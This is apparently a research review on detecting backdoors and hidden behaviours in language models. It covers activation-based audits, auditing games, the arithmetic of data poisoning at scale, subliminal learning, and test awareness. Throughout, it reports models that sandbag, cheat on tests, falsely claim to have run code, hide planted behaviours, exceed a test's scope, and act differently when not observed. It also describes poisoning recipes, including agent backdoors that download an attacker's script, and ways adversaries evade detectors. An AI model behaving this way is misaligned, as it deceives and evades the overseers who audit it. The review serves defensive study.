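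The same directions can help an auditor who has no trigger in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three widely used models on a million conversations and read the ones with the most extreme similarities to these directions. Several directions in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 concerned emoji, and in a follow-up test Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. This approach cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. The largest weight changes also don't reflect everything in the training data. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the fine-tuning data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled for OLMo, another of the three models, but none of OLMo's directions concerned politics.

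### A reference model made to measure

Two models can differ for many reasons unrelated to a planted behaviour, and these differences can hide the ones that the behaviour causes. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) reduce the unrelated differences by fine-tuning a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations in every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference model starts as a public model, called the anchor, which they assume to be clean. The anchor need not be the model the suspect was trained from.

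The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect model's normal computations but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and scores each prompt by the remaining difference between their activations, measured as a distance or an angle. This is again standard outlier detection, with the trained anchor in place of a mean.

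Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some results for the angle-based score, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition.

| Suspect model | Condition for the behaviour | Prompts that meet it | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored Qwen 2.5 | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
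| Backdoored Qwen 2.5 | The prompt is overtly racist | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Sleeper agent | A fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 that hides its abilities | The prompt lacks or contains a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo trained to cheat on coding tests | The task reveals how it will be graded | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 as released | Politically sensitive topics in China | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek as released | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

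A real auditor would not have prompts that meet the secret condition, so Haselhorst and colleagues also scored a fixed pool of 518 topics with ten prompts each. For the first model, the topic "harry potter" scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither topic meets the condition, but both would give an auditor a good hint. For the cheating model, the one relevant topic ranked first. For DeepSeek, no relevant topic ranked in the top ten.

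The method has clear limits. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics, so the auditor can find it with the score only if the pool happens to include that string. The researchers also added a few topics close to the triggers to the pool, because they expected any large collection to contain similar prompts. The censorship result reflects a difference between models before and after chat training and doesn't show that anybody installed the behaviour on purpose.

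Haselhorst and colleagues tested an adaptive adversary who penalises the suspect model during training for having different activations from the anchor model. They conclude that evading the method means giving up the backdoor, but their results for the Harry Potter model leave some doubt. With a mild penalty, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggering prompts, while the "harry potter" topic fell from first to 31st of 518, just outside the top 5%. An attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time, although this one also activated on 8% of non-triggering prompts.

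Like any method that learns what is normal from the suspect model, the matching step can miss permanent objectives. If a model flatters everyone, its flattery also affects its responses to the 10,000 ordinary prompts, so the anchor learns to reproduce it and the difference disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude behaviours without a narrow condition from the method's scope. The plain average difference keeps the signal because it uses the reference model unchanged.

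### Auditing games

A score is useful only if it leads somebody to the right conclusion, and auditing games measure whether auditors reach it. In the 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. A later game used five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on certain tasks. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

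A human team can't usefully repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. The agent investigates each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and ends each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeds if any guess is right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. It uses a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continues as plain text without the usual chat format. The tools that used activations included sparse autoencoders, methods that translate activations into words, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. None of these is a robust estimator, and none did as well overall as the best tools that worked without activations.

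The benefit of white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. Each model was then trained not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. For models that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, whichever way the model had learned its behaviour. The agent did worst on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, succeeding in 22.2% of attempts across all tools.

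Models trained on conversations may have been harder partly because half of those conversations were ordinary. In the dilution experiments of Minder and colleagues, that proportion was enough to hide the traces of false facts.

Tools sometimes failed because the agent misused the evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. For a model opposed to AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's successes from one in 16 attempts to eight, while two of the tools without white-box access raised them to 15.

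These models have learned not to admit to their planted behaviours, which makes them partly like models whose behaviours were carefully hidden. But that training targeted what they say, not the traces in their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that narrow fine-tuning may make them easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour develops gradually during broader training.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

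In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use fine-tuning to test whether a model has a behaviour that the auditor already suspects. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour under some secret condition only has to extend it to other situations, which is easier than learning it from scratch when so few parameters can change.

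The score is the strength of the behaviour after this restricted training, divided by its strength after training all the parameters. Neither model learns anything if too few parameters are trained, and both learn the behaviour easily if too many are. The useful share of parameters was usually between 3% and 25%.

Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when the prompt said that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard ways of provoking a confession or a slip did not distinguish the two models in a pair, but training 5% of the parameters did. The training method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but not identical to it. The researchers chose those seven because the behaviour was clearly visible in them, so the harder AuditBench models remain untested.

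This is supervised testing and involves no robust estimation. It can detect permanent objectives as well as conditional ones because it doesn't rely on a clean majority of prompts or activations, but the auditor needs a comparison model. This can be a similar model without the behaviour or the same model trained on unrelated behaviours.

Kane and colleagues also applied it to a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that make it do this. With 5% of the trainable parameters, false reports of running code reached 64% of the strength that full training gave, compared with 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found. The result therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of planted models. But nobody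 had trained Qwen to conceal the behaviour, and the researchers knew which behaviour to look for.

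## Frontier models: the arithmetic of scale and the evidence from audits

Frontier models, AI companies' most capable models, learn from far more text than the test models in these experiments. If attackers need roughly the same number of poisoned documents for every model, the contamination fraction ε shrinks as the dataset grows, leaving a weaker signal for a spectral filter to detect.

### A near-constant number of documents

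The main evidence is a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, varying the model size (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters) and the number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

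Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents the rise was above 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size.

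Two other behaviours also depended on the count. The researchers trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) to comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the second attack's success.

These behaviours are simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

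Later work found that the number of poisoned examples needed varies widely with the behaviour and the training method. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) needed only 23 in one short fine-tuning run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce an attack that worked more than 90% of the time. *SilentCall* trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. This backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

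The most realistic follow-up is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The poisoned pretraining documents stated a rule in ordinary prose. For example, a note about a routine software fix mentioned that a certain file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

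With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts that contained a file path with the word "anthropic" in it. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the figure was 10.5%. With the rare string and only 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, from a single training run. So 250 documents are enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but a reliable agent backdoor may take thousands of times as many.

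It isn't clear whether larger models are easier or harder to attack. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in every set-up. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. Their poison, placed in public discussions, made a model favour one name over another. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of this effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two studies implanted very different behaviours, and all of these models are tiny by frontier standards.

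### The same 250 examples in a growing dataset

If k of n examples are poisoned, the contamination fraction is ε = k/n. The table assumes k = 250 and representations with d = 4,096 dimensions. Its results come from putting k/n into the earlier formulas, and none of the cited papers gives them. Distances are in standard deviations of the clean data, σ, and the last column assumes perfect whitening.

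| Examples (n) | Poisoned share | Distance the separation lemma requires | Distance at which the top eigenvector starts to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 49σ | 9σ |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 155σ | 16σ |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 490σ | 28σ |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 1,550σ | 51σ |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 4,900σ | 90σ |

With a billion examples, the top eigenvector carries no information about the poisoned group unless the group's centre is further from the clean centre than a typical clean example, which is 64σ away. The lemma's requirement becomes unrealistic with far fewer examples. For the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents, the lemma requires a distance of about 1,900σ, and the eigenvector becomes informative at about 57σ, if clean documents are as long as poisoned ones.

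Attacks that need more poisoned documents are much easier to detect. Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents are 0.1% of roughly 500 million documents of the same length. If they formed a single tight group, the top eigenvector would start to respond at a distance of only 1.7σ. For their weak backdoor, with 2,500 documents, the distance would be 24σ.

The theorem on robust covariance is even further out of reach. To make the error of order ε, the 2016 method of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs on the order of d²/ε² samples. Replacing ε with k/n turns this into

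k ≥ d√n,

ignoring constants. For 100,000 examples, k would have to be 1.3 million, which is more than the whole dataset. For a billion examples it would have to be 130 million. Adding clean data only raises the requirement, so 250 poisoned examples never meet it.

Robust estimation also helps less here, because such a small group barely changes the ordinary estimates. Even at 90σ, 250 examples among a billion shift the mean by about 0.00002σ and add 0.002σ² to the variance in one direction. An auditor could use the ordinary mean and covariance with almost no loss of accuracy, but would still struggle to detect the group. An adversary could distort these estimates by placing a few points extremely far away, but those points would be easy to find.

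### Finding a useful slice

Detection becomes much easier if the auditor can find a small slice of the data that contains the poison. In a slice of 10,000 examples that includes all 250 poisoned examples, ε is 2.5%. The lemma then requires about 15σ, and the top eigenvector starts to respond at about 5σ. If the slice includes only 50 of the 250, the eigenvector's threshold rises to 11σ, which is still far below 90σ. In the image experiments, the label "deer" identified such a slice.

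Filtering a single random slice is useless, since 10,000 examples drawn from a billion would contain 0.0025 poisoned ones on average. A developer could instead divide the whole dataset into 100,000 slices and filter each one. If the 2018 filter assumed 250 poisoned examples per slice, it would discard 375 from each, or 37.5 million in total. The developer might accept losing 3.75% of its data, but the filter would remove the most unusual material first, and some of that is valuable.

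The auditor could group documents by website or account. As with the cat pictures, this fails if the attacker uses many accounts, which is easy to do in public discussions, where Graf and colleagues put their poison.

Souly and colleagues started each poisoned document with an excerpt from a large text collection, so the poison covered as many topics as the collection did. Hu and colleagues generated theirs from 10,000 topics in computing infrastructure, in up to 50 styles per topic, such as a forum answer or a manual page. With 500,000 documents, each topic would have 50 on average, but with 2,500 there would be only one for every four topics. A slice covering all of computing infrastructure would contain all of these poisoned documents but would be very large.

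An auditor could instead select training documents by behaviour, for example by collecting every document that contains a command to download and run a script. This slice would contain all of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents, whatever their topic. Genuine installation guides contain similar commands, so most of the slice would probably be clean, as robust methods require. The auditor must think of the dangerous behaviour in advance, but that is easier than guessing the trigger. Specifying the behaviour is much harder for a secret loyalty, which can show up in almost any kind of advice.

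How much a filter must remove depends on the attack. With 250 gibberish documents, removing 150 would leave 100, too few for the backdoor to work. But removing 99.5% of the agent poison would still leave 2,500 documents and a weak backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost all of the poison.

### Poison that looks ordinary

Slicing by behaviour fails if the documents don't show the behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered such a case, which they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a "teacher" model prompted to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on these lists sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too, although the lists never mention them.

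If all the fine-tuning data come from the teacher, ε is 1 and there is no clean majority. A filter could compare the lists only with one another, and all of them carry the trait. An auditor might do better by comparing them with lists from a model that had no such prompt. Reading the lists would not help, because the signal mainly affects a student that started from the same weights as the teacher.

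In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had produced for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, the trigger, and to none of the others.

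The explanation they propose is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether German goes with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. Training favours the task, which is the stronger feature, so ordinary conversations are unaffected. The clean lists rule that explanation out and leave the name. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when somebody mentions the name is

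L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned lists give L = 3% by themselves and 76% with the clean lists added.

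Adding clean data doesn't always strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In earlier experiments without a trigger, which Clarke and colleagues cite, subliminal learning nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their prompts, the German answers stopped too. With 100,000 clean lists, the effect also required at least about 500 poisoned ones. Adding clean data began to weaken the effect once a training batch held less than one poisoned example on average. So clean data may not strengthen the effect of 250 poisoned documents among a billion.

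This complicates searching the dataset slice by slice. A slice consisting only of poison could look harmless when a developer trains a small model on it to see what it learns. It is safer to train on the full dataset and then examine the slice's representations in that network, because only the full dataset is sure to contain the contrast that teaches the network to respond to the trigger.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters for frontier models. The title of the 2026 paper calls the whole effect an artefact of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a small Gemma model, the German answers appeared but then vanished in later epochs in most runs. The strengthening effect of clean data is more general, though. They also found it when they trained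 all the weights of a small image classifier. Adding 9,000 clean handwritten digits to 500 poisoned ones raised the backdoor's success rate on other digits from 10% to 61%.

### What real activations look like

With Gaussian data, an auditor could avoid the 90σ problem by whitening the data and ranking examples by their distance from the mean. The squared distance would average 4,096 for clean examples, and the largest among a billion of them would be about 4,660. If the poisoned group were centred 24σ away, its squared distances would average 4,096 + 24² = 4,672, so about half its members would lie further out than every clean example. This works because extreme values are very rare in a Gaussian distribution.

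Real data usually have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Under Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard example of moderately heavy tails, about 50,000 out of a billion examples would lie more than ten standard deviations from the mean in any one direction. A Gaussian would produce none. If 250 poisoned examples sat at that distance, clean ones would outnumber them 200 to one.

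Clipping extreme values limits their influence, but in heavy-tailed data it can also discard useful information carried by rare examples. A low clipping limit loses more of this information, and a high one gives the poison more influence. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this trade-off in a simple regression model. If the chance of a value above u falls like u⁻³, then with plenty of data and the best clipping limit, the damage from poisoning is proportional to ε^(4/3), where ε is the poisoned share of the data. In smooth models without this trade-off, the damage is proportional to ε². Reducing the poisoned share a hundredfold therefore cuts the damage about 460-fold instead of 10,000-fold. The theory concerns a model's overall accuracy and doesn't cover backdoors.

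Language models also produce a few enormous activations in normal operation. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition of a "massive" activation as one that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs.

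One such coordinate can dominate a covariance matrix. If an activation is 1,000 times the typical size at one in 1,000 token positions, it adds about 1,000 times the typical variance. A poisoned group with a 2.5% share at a distance of 10σ adds only 2.4 times the typical variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of about 8,000 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models like this, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, where the study measured maxima of only 30 to 40, it took hundreds of directions to account for the same share, so an auditor can't assume that a setting tuned on one model will suit another.

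*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found the extreme values in fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. An auditor can easily deal with some of these values by leaving those tokens out. Developers may also be able to prevent the outliers, since one team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual ones by changing the training algorithm.

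Other coordinates are harder to dismiss because they are extreme at many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) counted 10 of these in one version of Llama 2 and 25 in a larger one, and none were the coordinates with massive activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that last-layer coordinates with extreme values for most inputs help the model predict common words. Whitening scales these coordinates down, but deleting them would change the computation being audited.

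### Rare but harmless

Even a perfect outlier detector finds whatever is unusual, and a billion web documents include many unusual but harmless groups, which might be 250 recipes in a minority language or 250 error logs from one make of printer. Each group can have its own direction in the representations, just as a poisoned group can. The same problem arose on a small scale with hats on cats, but here an auditor would face thousands of rare features at once.

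Suppose 10,000 harmless groups stand out as clearly as the poison. An AI system could cheaply read ten documents from each, or 100,000 in total. This many false alarms would therefore be tolerable if the reader could recognise poison by reading it. An AI reader would probably notice a software note containing instructions for agents to run a stranger's script, but it would see nothing wrong with poison in the form of a list of numbers.

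Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for cases in which one of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

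There were 2.3 million flagged transcripts for each real incident, and the search was still practical. But it relied on signs that people could specify in advance, and nobody knows how many incidents it missed. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four incidents.

### What developers and evaluators have disclosed

Developers now publish arguments about whether their models have dangerous hidden goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which resembles a backdoor. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. It also rates the risk from misalignment deliberately engineered by a malicious trainer as low. The evidence includes experience with earlier models,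 experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Anthropic lists as a limitation that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from the report, so they ran no tests on the models' activations. They began before Anthropic's announcement on independent evaluators and lacked the access to information that it described. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it.

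METR's earlier reviews also relied largely on documents. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used Anthropic's report, the system card (the document that accompanies a model's release), outside research and its own measurements of what the model could do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this work to four companies and assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

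No developer or evaluator mentioned here is known to have used robust estimation to search a frontier model for hidden behaviours. Companies keep some of their methods private, so one may have tried it. But the public case for these models' safety doesn't rely on robust statistics, and the theorems about contaminated data don't support it.

Companies test their audits on models with planted behaviours. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 Anthropic study which found that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. Catching an overt saboteur is easier than catching one that waits for a trigger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do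 well on the published tests.

### When a model recognises a test

An auditor usually collects activations by running a model on test prompts. If the model can detect tests and misbehaves only when it doesn't detect one, the sample may contain no examples of the bad behaviour. In that case the contamination fraction is zero, and no statistic calculated from the sample can reveal the behaviour.

Suppose an auditor uses 10,000 prompts and the model mistakes 100 of them for real use. With 4,096 whitened dimensions, the top eigenvector starts to separate these 100 when their activations lie about 8σ from the rest. If the model mistakes only ten, the required distance rises to 25σ. Hidden behaviour is therefore harder to detect in a model that recognises tests more reliably, whether the auditor uses activation statistics or reads the answers.

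Test awareness can also create a misleading signal. If the model recognises half of the prompts as tests, and this shifts its activations on them by 5σ, the shift adds 6.25σ² to the variance. A harmful behaviour that causes an equally large shift on 1% of the prompts adds only 0.25σ². The top eigenvector would therefore mostly separate realistic prompts from artificial ones. Similarly, if the auditor set a run-time filter's threshold on test prompts, the filter might flag ordinary use as anomalous.

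Two pieces of evidence suggest that this matters for frontier models. In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The second piece of evidence is secondhand. The essay *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case* cites a system card in which researchers found directions in a model's activations that represent being tested, and saw more misaligned behaviour when they suppressed those directions.

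If that finding is right, suppressing those directions while the model runs could bring out behaviour that it otherwise shows only in real use. Deleting them from activations already collected would not, because the model would still have behaved as it does in a test. An auditor could also collect activations from real use, where the behaviour is more likely to occur. But real conversations vary far more than test prompts, so they would produce more of the harmless outliers that make rare behaviours hard to pick out.
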